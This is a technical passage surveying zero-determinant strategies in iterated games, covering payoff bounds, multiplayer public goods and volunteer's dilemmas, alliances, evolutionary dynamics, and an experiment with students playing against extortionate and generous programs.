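$$3s_X + 7s_Y = 30 - 15m.$$

If the opponent always defects, play alternates between CD and DD. Then $s_X = 0.5$, $s_Y = 3$ and $m = \tfrac12$, and both sides of the equation equal 22.5. The opponent can move the payoffs off any one line by changing $m$, but for a zero-determinant strategy the coefficient of $m$ is 0, so changing $m$ does not move them off the line.

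A frequency constraint can be even less useful with more than two actions. Suppose player 1 copies the opponent's last move in rock-paper-scissors. By the identity, player 1 uses each action as often as the opponent does in the long run. But an opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors beats player 1 in every round after the first.

### How fast the relation takes hold

Suppose now that $p_{i,j} - \xi_{i,j} = \mu B$, where $B$ is a linear combination of payoff vectors and a constant, and $\mu$ is the scale. Dividing the identity by $\mu$ gives

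$$\left|\frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} B \cdot x(t)\right| \le \frac{1}{|\mu|\,T}.$$

So the expected average of $B$ tends to 0 against every opponent. With $\mu = 0.1$, it is within 0.01 of 0 after 1,000 rounds.

For the equalizer (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which fixes Y's payoff at 2, the Press-Dyson vector is $-0.2(V_2 - 2 \cdot \mathbf{1})$. Y's expected total payoff after $T$ rounds is therefore always within 5 points of $2T$.

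Akin explains the scale by pointing out that mixing a strategy with Repeat shrinks its Press-Dyson vector in proportion to the weight on Repeat. For example, the extortionate strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), with factor 3, is an even mixture of Repeat and (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0). A player who uses it in effect tosses a fair coin each round to decide whether to repeat their last action or follow the second strategy. The mixture and the second strategy enforce the same relation, but the bound on the total error in $(s_X - 1) - 3(s_Y - 1)$ is 26 points for the mixture and 13 for the second strategy.

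In *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, Ueda (2026) proves the bound for any finite game and any weighted sum of a player's Press-Dyson vectors. If action $j$ has weight $c_j$ and the weighted sum equals $B$, the expected total of $B$ never exceeds the largest weight minus the smallest. Ueda suggests looking for strategies that minimize this difference.

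Ueda also simulated an equalizer that pins Y's payoff at 2 with the largest possible scale, $|\mu| = \tfrac13$. Both players cooperated in the first round, and Y then moved at random. The average over a million runs stayed within the 3-point bound. The identity gives Y's exact expected lead over $2T$, $3(w_1 - w_{T+1})$, where $w_t$ is X's probability of cooperating in round $t$. In this match that probability settles at 3/7, so Y's expected lead settles at 12/7, about 1.7 points. If X opens with defection instead, $w_1 = 0$ and Y's expected total cannot exceed $2T$.

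These bounds apply to expected payoffs, but the result of a single match also depends on luck. X's random choice in each round has a variance of at most 1/4, and its deviations from the expected value are uncorrelated across rounds. Luck therefore adds a standard deviation of up to $1/(2|\mu|\sqrt{T})$ to the average of $B$. With $\mu = 0.1$ and 1,000 rounds, this limit is about 0.16, compared with 0.01 from the first and last rounds. Both effects shrink to 0 as the match gets longer, but the effect of luck shrinks more slowly.

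X can remove the luck if she remembers more. In 1980 Steven Smale proposed strategies that react to the players' average payoffs so far, and *Good Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Akin 2016) compares them with memory-one strategies. To hold Y at 2, X cooperates whenever his average is below 2 and defects whenever it is above. Y gets at least 3 in a round when X cooperates and at most 1 when she defects, so his total always moves back towards $2T$ and is never more than 3 points from it. This bound holds in every match, whereas a memory-one equalizer holds Y at 2 only on average over many matches.

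### Tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat

The identity also covers cases where the determinant formula gives 0/0, such as strict tit-for-tat against itself. Depending on where it starts, play stays at CC, stays at DD, or alternates between CD and DC, so any distribution of the form $(a, b, b, c)$ with $a + 2b + c = 1$ is stationary. The 3 × 3 subdeterminants are all 0, so they cannot be used to identify one of these distributions.

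The identity holds even when the stationary distribution is not unique, as when both players use tit-for-tat. Player 1's Press-Dyson vector is then $\tfrac15(V_1 - V_2)$, so the players' expected totals never differ by more than 5 points, whatever the starting state. If play starts at CD, player 2 is 5 points ahead after every odd round and level after every even one.

When both players use tit-for-tat, they enforce the same equation, that their average payoffs are equal, which doesn't determine what the common average is. Ueda and Tanaka (2018), in *Linear algebraic structure of zero-determinant strategies in repeated games*, use this pair as an example of dependent strategies, where the second player's relation adds nothing to the first's. The opening moves determine the common average.

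The outcome can also depend on chance. Suppose player 1 uses (1, 1/2, 1/2, 0), an even mixture of tit-for-tat and Repeat, against strict tit-for-tat, starting from CD. After CD, play moves to CC or DC with equal probability, and after DC it moves to CD or DD with equal probability. Play ends in permanent cooperation with probability 2/3 and in permanent defection with probability 1/3. The chain again has more than one stationary distribution, so the formula gives 0/0, but each player's expected average is 7/3. Player 1's probability of cooperating falls from 1 to 2/3 and the scale is 1/10, so player 1 ends up an expected 10/3 points behind in total. The expected gap per round tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

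### When the averages never settle

The limit-of-means distribution may not exist when the opponent has a long memory, as the example of Boerlijst and colleagues showed. Ueda considers a similar case in which player 1 uses tit-for-tat, while player 2 alternates between blocks of cooperation and defection, each block three times as long as the one before. The fraction of rounds in which player 2 has cooperated keeps swinging between about 3/4 and 1/4. Since player 1 copies each move one round later, both players' average payoffs swing between about 2.5 and 1.5.

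The players' totals never differ by more than 5 points, so the difference between their running averages tends to 0, even though neither average converges.

Akin's theorem does not assume that the limit exists, though Ueda says that Akin's proof did and so presents this case as unsolved until then. The theorem states that the average of the Press-Dyson vector tends to 0 for any sequence of distributions. When the averages do not converge, Akin looks at the values they keep returning to, and the relation holds at each of them. Ueda's advance is the explicit bound for all finite games.

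Akin later showed that the pairs of average payoffs that play keeps returning to always form a connected set, because one more round barely changes an average over many rounds. Against a zero-determinant strategy, this set is therefore either a single point or a segment of the enforced line. In Ueda's example, it is the segment from (1.5, 1.5) to (2.5, 2.5).

### Strategies that protect cooperation

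Akin used the identity mainly to find memory-one strategies that make cooperation safe, whether or not they are zero-determinant. Akin calls a strategy good if it always cooperates after mutual cooperation and if, whenever an opponent averages 3 or more against it, both players average exactly 3.

With the usual payoffs, the test takes a few lines. Let $v_1, \dots, v_4$ be the long-run frequencies of CC, CD, DC and DD. Since $p^1 = 1$, the identity becomes $(1 - p^2)v_2 = p^3 v_3 + p^4 v_4$. The opponent's payoff satisfies $s_Y - 3 = 2v_2 - 3v_3 - 2v_4$. Multiplying this by $1 - p^2$ and substituting gives

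$$(1-p^2)(s_Y - 3) = \bigl[2p^3 - 3(1-p^2)\bigr]v_3 + \bigl[2p^4 - 2(1-p^2)\bigr]v_4.$$

If both brackets are negative, $s_Y$ is at most 3, and it equals 3 only if $v_3 = v_4 = 0$. Then $v_2$ is also 0, so the players cooperate in essentially every round. Akin also proved the converse, that no strategy with $p^1 = 1$ other than Repeat is good if either bracket is 0 or positive.

Tit-for-tat and Grim pass this test. Win-stay, lose-shift just fails because its second bracket is exactly 0. A constant defector averages 3 against it, the same as under mutual cooperation, while the player using win-stay, lose-shift averages 0.5.

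*What You Gotta Know to Play Good in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) extends the test to games in which the two players have different payoffs. The conditions on X's strategy then involve only Y's payoffs, so X has to estimate how much Y values each outcome. All these guarantees concern long-run averages, which are unaffected by whatever an opponent gains by defecting in the first few rounds. Those gains do count when payoffs are discounted. In *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces*, McAvoy and Hauert (2015) proved a version of the payoff relation for discounted games, in which the player's opening move also matters.

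## 2014 to 2015: groups of players with two actions

The counting proof works for any number of players, so a member of a group can also enforce a linear relation between average payoffs, as long as the probabilities this requires lie between 0 and 1. But each player in a group has less influence on what the others earn. In 2014 two teams independently worked out how much control one player still has.

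### From 2ⁿ profiles to 2n cases

With two actions each, $n$ players can produce $2^n$ action profiles, and a memory-one strategy needs a cooperation probability for each profile. Ten players have 1,024 profiles. In many games, though, a player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many of the others cooperate. When $j$ others cooperate, the player receives $a_j$ for cooperating and $b_j$ for defecting.

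Suppose player $i$ wants to influence the mean payoff of the others. If $i$ cooperates along with $j$ of them, each of those $j$ players also has $j$ cooperators around them and gets $a_j$. Each of the $n-1-j$ defectors has $j+1$ and gets $b_{j+1}$. The same count for a round in which $i$ defects completes the pair of formulas for the others' mean payoff:

$$m_{C,j} = \frac{j\,a_j + (n-1-j)\,b_{j+1}}{n-1}, \qquad m_{D,j} = \frac{j\,a_{j-1} + (n-1-j)\,b_j}{n-1}.$$

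Both depend only on player $i$'s own action and the number $j$, so player $i$ needs just $2n$ probabilities, $p_{C,j}$ and $p_{D,j}$, or 20 in a ten-player game. The other players can use more elaborate rules, such as punishing particular players for past actions.

Let $Ec_{-i}$ be the mean of the other players' expected payoffs. Player $i$ aims for a line with slope $s$ and baseline $l$:

$$Ec_{-i} = s\,Ec_i + (1-s)\,l.$$

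The slope is the amount by which the others' mean rises when player $i$'s payoff rises by one point. For $s \neq 1$, the baseline is the payoff at which the two are equal. To enforce this line, player $i$ makes the Press-Dyson vector $\mu$ times the difference between the two sides in a single round:

$$p_{C,j} = 1 + \mu\,[\,s\,a_j + (1-s)\,l - m_{C,j}\,], \qquad p_{D,j} = \mu\,[\,s\,b_j + (1-s)\,l - m_{D,j}\,].$$

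This rearranges the design formula in *Cooperation and control in multiplayer social dilemmas* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2014). When $\mu$ is positive, the first bracket must be 0 or negative for every $j$ because no probability can exceed 1, and the second must be 0 or positive because no probability can be negative. If all the signs are right, a small enough $\mu$ makes every probability valid. The test is therefore whether, whatever the others do in that round, their mean is on or above the line when player $i$ cooperates and on or below it when player $i$ defects.

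### Pinning the others in a public goods game

In the public goods game, each player decides whether to put 1 point into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor $r$, with $1 < r < n$, and all $n$ players share it equally, including those who put nothing in. A contributor gets back $r/n$ of each point, so contributing always lowers a player's own payoff. If everyone contributes, each gains $r-1$, and if nobody does, each gets 0. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game* (Pan, Hao and colleagues, 2014) studies what one player can enforce in this game. Non-contributors in the paper keep an endowment of 1 point, so every payoff there is 1 higher than here.

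A player who wants to pin the others' mean sets $s = 0$. When player $i$ contributes, the others' mean rises by $r/n$. When one of the others contributes, their mean changes by $r/n - 1/(n-1)$, because the cost now falls inside their own group. Pinning works if player $i$'s contribution can outweigh anything the others do to their own mean, which leaves three ranges for $r$:

- If $r \le n/(n-1)$, player $i$ can pin the others' mean at any value from 0 to $r-1$.
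- If $n/(n-1) < r \le n/(n-2)$, player $i$ can pin it only at values from $r(n-1)/n - 1$ to $r/n$.
- If $r > n/(n-2)$, player $i$ cannot pin it at all.

In the middle range, the others can raise their mean payoff by $r(n-1)/n - 1$ if they all contribute, and player $i$ can shift it by $r/n$. Player $i$'s effect is at least as large as theirs exactly when $r \le n/(n-2)$, or equivalently $n \le 2r/(r-1)$. Pinning therefore requires a small group or a small multiplication factor.

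Take three players and $r = 1.6$. Player 1 can then pin the mean of the other two anywhere between 0.067 and 0.533. To hold it at 0.3 with $\mu = 3$, player 1 contributes with probability 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 after contributing alongside two, one or none of the others. After not contributing, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The outcomes against some simple opponents are:

| The other two players | How often player 1 contributes | Player 1's average | The others' averages | Their mean |
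|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always contribute | 0.4375 | 0.863 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One always contributes, one never does | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 and 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Neither ever contributes | 0.5625 | −0.263 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 |

The middle row shows that player 1 fixes only the mean of the other two players' payoffs, which can still be very unequal. In a public goods game with three or more players, no zero-determinant strategy can fix the payoff of one chosen opponent. The opponent would have to get at least the target payoff whenever player 1 contributes, and at most the target whenever player 1 does not. If only player 1 and the opponent contribute, the opponent gets $2r/n - 1$. If everyone except those two contributes, the opponent gets $r(n-2)/n$. The second payoff is larger than the first when $r < n$ and $n \ge 3$, so no target satisfies both conditions.

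Pan and colleagues ran the same game, with three players and $r = 1.6$, against randomly chosen pairs of opponents. When the player used a pinning strategy, the opponents' mean payoff stayed at about 0.15 in the units used here, while the player's own payoff varied. When the player used win-stay, lose-shift, the payoffs spread over an area. They also proved that, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a player in the public goods game cannot fix their own payoff.

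### The limit on extortion

An extortionate player in this game chooses baseline 0, the payoff when nobody contributes, and a slope between 0 and 1. The player's payoff is then $\chi = 1/s$ times the others' mean. (Pan and colleagues compare it with the others' total, so their ratio is smaller by a factor of $n-1$.) In a pair, $\chi$ can be as large as the player likes. In a larger group with $r > n/(n-1)$, it has an upper limit:

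$$\chi_{\max} = \frac{(n-1)\,r}{(n-1)\,r - n}.$$

This limit, $\chi_{\max}$, is the ratio of player $i$'s payoff to each other player's payoff in a round where player $i$ free-rides and all the others contribute. Player $i$ gets $r(n-1)/n$ and each of the others gets $r(n-1)/n - 1$. With three players and $r = 1.6$, the payoffs are 1.067 and 0.067, so the limit is 16. A player who demanded a larger ratio would fall short of that ratio even in this round, although free-riding is supposed to put the player on or ahead of the line.

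| Players (with $r = 1.6$) | Values at which one player can pin the others' mean | Largest extortion factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 0.6 | No limit |
| 3 | 0.067 to 0.533 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.28 to 0.32 | 4.57 |
| 6 | None | 4 |
| 10 | None | 3.27 |
| Very many | None | 2.67 |

For very large groups, the limit on the extortion factor approaches $r/(r-1)$, which is high when $r$ is close to 1. But as Pan and colleagues point out, players then gain very little from the others' contributions, so even a large factor brings the extortioner almost nothing.

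At the limit, extortion becomes free-riding. The design formula then gives $p_{D,j} = 0$ for every $j$, so a player who has stopped contributing never starts again. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, list "always defect" as a zero-determinant strategy with this slope. In a two-player game, always defecting gives a line with a negative slope, and extortionate strategies with any factor have slopes between that one and the slope of tit-for-tat.

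### Any symmetric social dilemma

The theory of Hilbe and colleagues covers all symmetric games that meet three conditions. Nobody loses when another player switches to cooperation, defectors get more than cooperators in any mixed group, and everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, a preprint first written in 2014, prove that a player can enforce a line with $s < 1$ if and only if

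$$\max_j \left\{ b_j - \frac{j\,(b_j - a_{j-1})}{(1-s)(n-1)} \right\} \;\le\; l \;\le\; \min_j \left\{ a_j + \frac{(n-1-j)(b_{j+1} - a_j)}{(1-s)(n-1)} \right\},$$

where $j$ runs from 0 to $n-1$. This is the sign test from above, solved for the baseline. It implies that the baseline lies between $b_0$, the payoff when all defect, and $a_{n-1}$, the payoff when all cooperate. The slope must be at least $-1/(n-1)$. They also proved that $\mu$ has to be positive in these games.

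A player who sets $s = 1$ is fair, because their payoff then equals the mean of the others'. Such strategies exist in every one of these games and for any group size. For the public goods game, one of them is proportional tit-for-tat:

$$p_{C,j} = p_{D,j} = \frac{j}{n-1}.$$

The player cooperates with a probability equal to the fraction of the others who cooperated in the last round. In the long run, the player contributes as often as the others do on average. Everyone gets the same share of the pool, so payoffs differ only by how much each player has contributed. The player's payoff therefore equals the others' mean payoff. For two players, this rule is ordinary tit-for-tat. Earlier researchers had mostly studied a different generalization, in which a player cooperates if at least a fixed number of the others did. Hilbe and colleagues note that such threshold rules do not enforce a linear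 relation or make the outcome fair.

A strategy that is fair in this sense does not make everyone's payoffs equal. If one of two opponents always contributes and the other never does, a player using proportional tit-for-tat gets 0.3 with $r = 1.6$, while the contributor gets −0.2 and the non-contributor gets 0.8. Fair strategies exist in infinitely repeated games without discounting, but Govaert and Cao (2019) proved in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* that none exist when players discount future payoffs.

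An extortionate player sets $l = b_0$ and a slope between 0 and 1. A generous player uses the same range of slopes with $l = a_{n-1}$, so its payoff falls further below the full-cooperation payoff than the others' average does. The table below compares the three kinds for three players, $r = 1.6$ and $\mu = 1$. Its last two columns give the averages when one opponent always contributes and the other never does.

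| Strategy | Probability of contributing after contributing with 2, 1, 0 others | Probability after not contributing, with 2, 1, 0 others | Own average | Others' mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional tit-for-tat | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Extortionate, $s = 1/2$ | 0.70, 0.47, 0.23 | 0.47, 0.23, 0 | 0.391 | 0.196 |
| Generous, $s = 1/2$ | 1, 0.77, 0.53 | 0.77, 0.53, 0.30 | 0.209 | 0.404 |

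In their 2015 paper, Hilbe and colleagues give a quick way to recognize a zero-determinant strategy in the public goods game. Each additional cooperator among the others must change the player's probability of cooperating by the same amount, and the difference between $p_{C,j}$ and $p_{D,j}$ must be the same for every $j$. All the strategies in the table meet both conditions. In a three-player game, a player who cooperates whenever at least one of the others did violates the first condition, because the first cooperator among the others raises the probability from 0 to 1 and the second leaves it unchanged.

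### The volunteer's dilemma

In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone gets a benefit $b$ if at least one player pays a cost $c$, where $c < b$, and nobody gets anything otherwise. Additional volunteers pay the cost without adding to the benefit. So $a_j = b - c$ for every $j$, while $b_j = b$ for $j \ge 1$ and $b_0 = 0$. The general condition for $s < 1$ reduces to

$$\max\left\{0,\ b - \frac{c}{(1-s)(n-1)}\right\} \le l \le b - c.$$

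Proportional tit-for-tat is again fair, since the payoffs differ only in how often each player has paid $c$. Extortion is much weaker than in the public goods game. An extortioner's best round is one in which exactly one other player volunteers. The extortioner then gets $b$ and the others get $b - c/(n-1)$ on average, and the ratio of these payoffs is the largest extortion factor. With $b = 1.5$ and $c = 1$, it is 1.5 for three players and about 1.29 for four, and it falls towards 1 as the group grows. A single player can fix the others' payoff only in a two-player game, and only at $b - c$.

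The name "generous" can be misleading in this game, because the players do better with one volunteer than with several. With three players, $b = 1.5$ and $c = 1$, a generous player with slope 1/2 enforces $Ec_{-i} - 0.5 = \tfrac12(Ec_i - 0.5)$. If neither of the others ever volunteers, the generous player averages 0.1 and each of them averages 0.3. If one of them always volunteers and the other never does, the generous player ends up never volunteering and gets 1.5, while the others average 1. The generous player therefore bears more of any shortfall from 0.5 but also gets more of any gain above it.

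### Alliances

In both games, a single player loses influence as the group grows. Hilbe and colleagues showed that players can regain influence if several of them use the same zero-determinant strategy. They call these players an alliance and the rest outsiders. Outsiders may play any way they like, including coordinating with each other.

Suppose $k$ allies each enforce a line with the same slope $s$ and baseline $l$. Each ally's line concerns the mean of all the other players, which includes the fellow allies. Adding up the $k$ equations and collecting the allies' payoffs on one side gives a line between the outsiders' mean payoff and the allies' mean payoff. It has the same baseline but a new slope $s_A$:

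$$s_A = \frac{s(n-1) - (k-1)}{n-k}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad (1-s_A)(n-k) = (1-s)(n-1).$$

The game limits the right-hand side of the second equation, so $s_A$ can move further from 1 when there are fewer outsiders, and the relation can be more lopsided. A fair alliance stays fair at any size, since $s = 1$ gives $s_A = 1$.

In the three-player example with $r = 1.6$, one player can pin the mean payoff of the other two at no more than 0.533. If two players both use the generous strategy from the table above, then $s_A = (0.5 \cdot 2 - 1)/1 = 0$. Neither pins anyone's payoff alone, but together they hold the third player's payoff at exactly 0.6, the payoff for full cooperation.

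For the public goods game, Hilbe and colleagues derive thresholds for the fraction of the group that has to join:

- An alliance can extort with any factor, and can pin the outsiders' mean at any value from 0 to $r-1$, if $k/n \ge (r-1)/r$.
- It can pin the outsiders' mean at some value, though perhaps not at every one, if $k/n \ge \dfrac{(n-2)(r-1)}{n + (n-2)r}$.

In a group of 20 with $r = 4$, these come to 15 and 12 players:

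| Allies among 20 players | Largest extortion factor | Values at which they can pin the outsiders' mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | None |
| 8 | 1.71 | None |
| 12 | 2.67 | 1.425 to 1.575 |
| 14 | 6 | 0.633 to 2.367 |
| 15 | No limit | 0 to 3 |

The threshold of 15 comes from the case where no ally contributes. If the five outsiders each contribute 1 point, the pool grows to 20 points, and each of the 20 players receives 1. The outsiders break even, and the allies gain 1 each. With 15 or more free riders, the outsiders can no longer profit from contributing, even if they all contribute.

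No alliance in the volunteer's dilemma can reach that point, because a single outsider can always get $b - c$ by volunteering. Even an alliance of all but one player can achieve an extortion factor of at most $b/(b-c)$, which is 3 for $b = 1.5$ and $c = 1$. Only an alliance of this size can fix the remaining player's payoff, and only at $b - c$.

Allies can choose different baselines, since the alliance's baseline is then the average of theirs, but they need the same slope. If their slopes differ, the outsiders' mean payoff depends on how payoffs are divided within the alliance, so the alliance's mean and the outsiders' mean no longer determine each other.

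Pan and colleagues considered a looser kind of collusion. Some columns of the determinant contain products of two players' probabilities. In principle, the two players could choose their strategies so that such a column matches the payoff combination, even though neither uses a zero-determinant strategy alone. Pan and colleagues argued in the preprint that this is generally impossible. The published version, *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* (Pan, Hao and colleagues, 2015), describes it as an extension that deserves further study.

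The best strategy for an alliance depends on its members' goals. Hilbe and colleagues simulated a public goods game with seven players and $r = 3$, in which alliances of various sizes met 500 groups of outsiders with random memory-one strategies. Extortionate alliances gained the most relative to the outsiders, and fair alliances reduced inequality in the group. But once an alliance was large enough, its members earned the highest absolute payoffs by being generous. Fair and extortionate players withhold contributions when outsiders free-ride, which also hurts their allies, who respond by withholding theirs.

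A different question is whether a lone player would want to stay out of a group of generous players. If everyone uses the same generous strategy, each gets the full-cooperation payoff. Someone who deviates faces an alliance of the other $n-1$, whose effective slope is $s(n-1) - (n-2)$. In games where full cooperation gives the best group payoff and full defection the worst, deviating does not pay if this slope is 0 or positive, meaning

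$$s \ge \frac{n-2}{n-1}.$$

If the slope is below this value, the deviator's payoff rises as the allies' mean payoff falls, so the deviator gains by free-riding. In a pair, every generous strategy has a high enough slope. In a group of ten, the slope has to be at least 8/9, which is nearly fair. The range of stable generous strategies shrinks as the group grows. In Hilbe and colleagues' simulations of evolving populations, generosity gave way to selfish strategies in large groups.

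## 2012 to 2026: evolving, learning and human opponents

A player who enforces a payoff relation confines the payoffs to a line, but the opponents' behaviour determines where on that line they fall. The relation's value to the player therefore depends on how opponents act when they can change their strategies. Researchers have studied this in evolving populations, in groups where one member keeps the same strategy, and in laboratory experiments with people.

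### Meeting one's own kind

As Sigmund and Nowak noted, successful extortioners meet each other more often as they spread through a population. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, therefore applied a test that John Maynard Smith devised for animal behaviour. Suppose almost everyone uses strategy I and a few newcomers use strategy J. Strategy I is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy J, I-players earn more than J-players against I, or earn the same against I but more against J.

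Equalizers always tie on the first part of the test, because an equalizer gives every opponent the same payoff, including another equalizer. The second part decides. Adami and Hintze's example is (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which holds every opponent at 2 points:

| Opponent | Equalizer's average against it | Opponent's average against the equalizer | Opponent's average against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
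| Always defect | 0.75 | 2 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.45 | 2 | 3 |
| Always cooperate | 3.67 | 2 | 3 |

The equalizer beats win-stay, lose-shift in every long match but loses to it in evolution. If a share $x$ of the population are equalizers and the rest play win-stay, lose-shift, the equalizers average $2x + 2.45(1-x)$ and the others average $2x + 3(1-x)$, which is more whenever $x < 1$. Only unconditional cooperators do worse than equalizers.

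Adami and Hintze checked the calculation by simulating 1,024 individuals who each played eight randomly chosen others. At every step, copies of successful players replaced 0.1% of the population. Win-stay, lose-shift displaced the equalizer whether equalizers started at 40% or 60% of the population.

They then let strategies mutate, with a 1% chance of redrawing each probability at random. A population of equalizers evolved over about 500 generations into a forgiving cooperator, (0.935, 0.229, 0.266, 0.42). Without mutation the equalizer would have narrowly beaten this strategy, because it earns 2.125 against the cooperator, while the cooperator earns 2.11 against itself. But the four probabilities of a zero-determinant strategy must satisfy an exact equation, and a mutant's almost never do.

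Extortioners fail even the first part of the test. They average 1 against each other, while a lone cooperator among extortioners with factor 3 averages 1.91.

As a solution, Adami and Hintze suggested cooperating with one's own kind and using the equalizer only on others. If players can recognize each other by some tag, this strategy takes over a population of defectors once its share exceeds 20%. If the defectors also recognize and cooperate with each other, the tagged equalizers need a share above 9/13, or about 69%.

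### Extortion as a stepping stone

The test for stability doesn't show whether unstable strategies affect how a population evolves. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) studied evolution among all the strategies in the prisoner's dilemma that enforce a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. Each strategy is described by the line's slope $s$ and baseline $l$, which is also what the strategy earns against itself. In their model, everyone in the population uses the same strategy until a slightly different mutant does better and replaces it.

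If a mutant raises the baseline by a small amount $\varepsilon$, solving the two players' linear equations shows that the mutant gains $s\varepsilon/(1+s)$ and its partner gains $\varepsilon/(1+s)$. A small change in the slope changes neither payoff. In a very large population the partner's gain hardly matters, because the other residents almost never meet the mutant. The baseline therefore rises when the slope is positive and falls when it is negative.

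In a population of $N$ players, each resident meets the mutant in one match out of $N-1$ and benefits from it. The mutant gets ahead only if

$$s > \frac{1}{N-1}.$$

In a population of two, no slope below 1 makes generosity stable, so selection pushes the pair towards mutual defection. In a population of 100, an extortioner is stable only if its extortion factor is above 99. The same threshold limits generosity, so a generous player whose shortfall is twice the opponent's, which means a slope of 1/2, is stable only in populations of more than three.

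Extortioners can help a population move from defection to cooperation. A player who always defects enforces a payoff line with a negative slope, so small steps towards cooperation do not raise a player's payoff in a population of defectors. An extortioner earns 1 against defectors, as they do against each other, and can spread by chance. Once extortioners have spread, the slope is positive, and mutants with higher baselines do better until the population is generous. When Hilbe and colleagues barred extortioners from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size, and large populations almost never reached cooperation.

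Generous strategies have a similar weakness. Among generous players, unconditional cooperators earn 3, the same as the generous players, and can also spread by chance. They enforce a negative slope, and the population then slides back towards defection. The simulated populations went through this cycle, but the larger ones spent more time cooperating. In one comparison, the larger population's average payoff was more than six times the smaller one's.

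Stewart and Plotkin had reached a similar conclusion by a different method. According to Hilbe and colleagues, Stewart and Plotkin showed that in large populations many generous strategies give no mutant a selective advantage and can replace any non-cooperative zero-determinant strategy. Generous players pass the test that extortioners fail, because two generous players give each other 3 points and nobody can earn more than 3 against either.

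When Hilbe and colleagues allowed players to use any memory-one strategy, selection still favoured extortioners in small populations and generous players in large ones. Selection disfavoured zero-determinant strategies as a class as populations grew, because most of them are neither extortionate nor generous and appear only briefly.

Whether extortion survives also depends on how players change strategies. *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) studies players who interact only with their neighbours. If players imitate more successful neighbours, extortion and unconditional cooperation both die out. If players instead switch to strategies that would give them a higher payoff against their current neighbours, both can survive alongside defection, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, provided that the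 temptation to defect is large enough or some players have many more neighbours than others.

### Larger groups

In their 2015 study, Hilbe and colleagues asked whether generosity also succeeds in the public goods game. They simulated 100 players who repeatedly formed random groups of $n$, with a multiplication factor of 2. A player compared their payoff $\pi$ with a role model's payoff $\pi'$ and copied the role model with probability

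$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi'-\pi)}},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of selection. With $\beta = 10$, a role model who is 0.1 points ahead gets copied 73% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the figure is 52%.

The players had five strategies: always defect, always cooperate, proportional tit-for-tat, and an extortionate and a generous strategy, both with slope 0.8. With $\beta = 10$ and groups of four, generous players could not spread among defectors on their own. They took over when extortioners or proportional tit-for-tat players were available to displace defectors first. With all five strategies present, the population cycled between cooperation and defection. In groups of eight, only defectors and extortioners spread.

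The difference comes from the payoff of a single defector among generous players. Full cooperation gives everyone 1 point. In a group of four, the defector gets 0.69 and would do better to cooperate. In a group of eight, the defector gets 1.20, because the generous players forgive too much and punish too weakly. With slope 0.8, generosity is not stable in groups of more than six, and in the simulations generous players were the most common type only in groups of fewer than six.

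The result also held without the restriction to five strategies. In a second set of simulations, with $\beta = 1$ and a multiplication factor of 2.4, ten million random mutants could use any memory-one strategy. Average payoffs were close to the maximum of 1.4 in small groups and dropped in larger ones. Win-stay, lose-shift, which in a group means cooperating only if everyone took the same action in the last round, did better than the zero-determinant strategies at first. The population spent more than 20% of its time near this strategy in groups of fewer than five and 12% in groups of seven, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Hilbe and colleagues also cite work in which win-stay, lose-shift remains successful in large groups if the multiplication factor grows in proportion to group size, a condition few real public goods would meet.

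In another test, following Press and Dyson, one player kept a fixed strategy while the others in the group tried alternatives and tended to keep those that earned them more. In small groups, fixed players with higher slopes earned more, and proportional tit-for-tat, with slope 1, earned the most. In groups of eight, the others ended up behaving in much the same way whatever the fixed player did, except that they defected if that player always cooperated. The fixed player still enforced the same relation with the group's mean payoff, but this no longer gave the others much reason to cooperate. Forming an alliance is one way to regain that influence.

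### People against programs

Extortioners are at a disadvantage in evolving populations partly because they meet each other. A computer program that always extorts a human opponent avoids this problem. In a 2014 experiment, Hilbe and colleagues had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds against one of four programs. The payoffs were €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and €0. The students did not know the number of rounds or that their opponent was a program. Against each program, a student's best response was to cooperate in every round.

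| Program | Slope | Students | Program's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 1/3 | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | 2/3 | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 2/3 | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 1/3 | 16 | €0.237 |

Each extortionate program earned more than its human opponents, as the theory requires, and each generous program earned less. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Against a fully cooperative student, the strongly extortionate program would have earned about €0.37 a round, almost twice what it actually earned.

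The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs and in 67.7% against generous ones. Against the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against the extortionate ones, it rose only from 30% to 40%, which could be chance, and a third of the students never cooperated in the last ten rounds. Cooperating 10% less often against the strong extortioner cost the student €0.011 a round and the program €0.029.

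Slow learning could explain some of this, but the generous programs were just as hard to figure out and offered similar incentives. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022) reanalyses the data and suggests a conflict of motives as an explanation. Cooperating fully maximizes one's own payoff against either kind of program, but it makes the two payoffs equal against a generous program and as unequal as possible against an extortioner.

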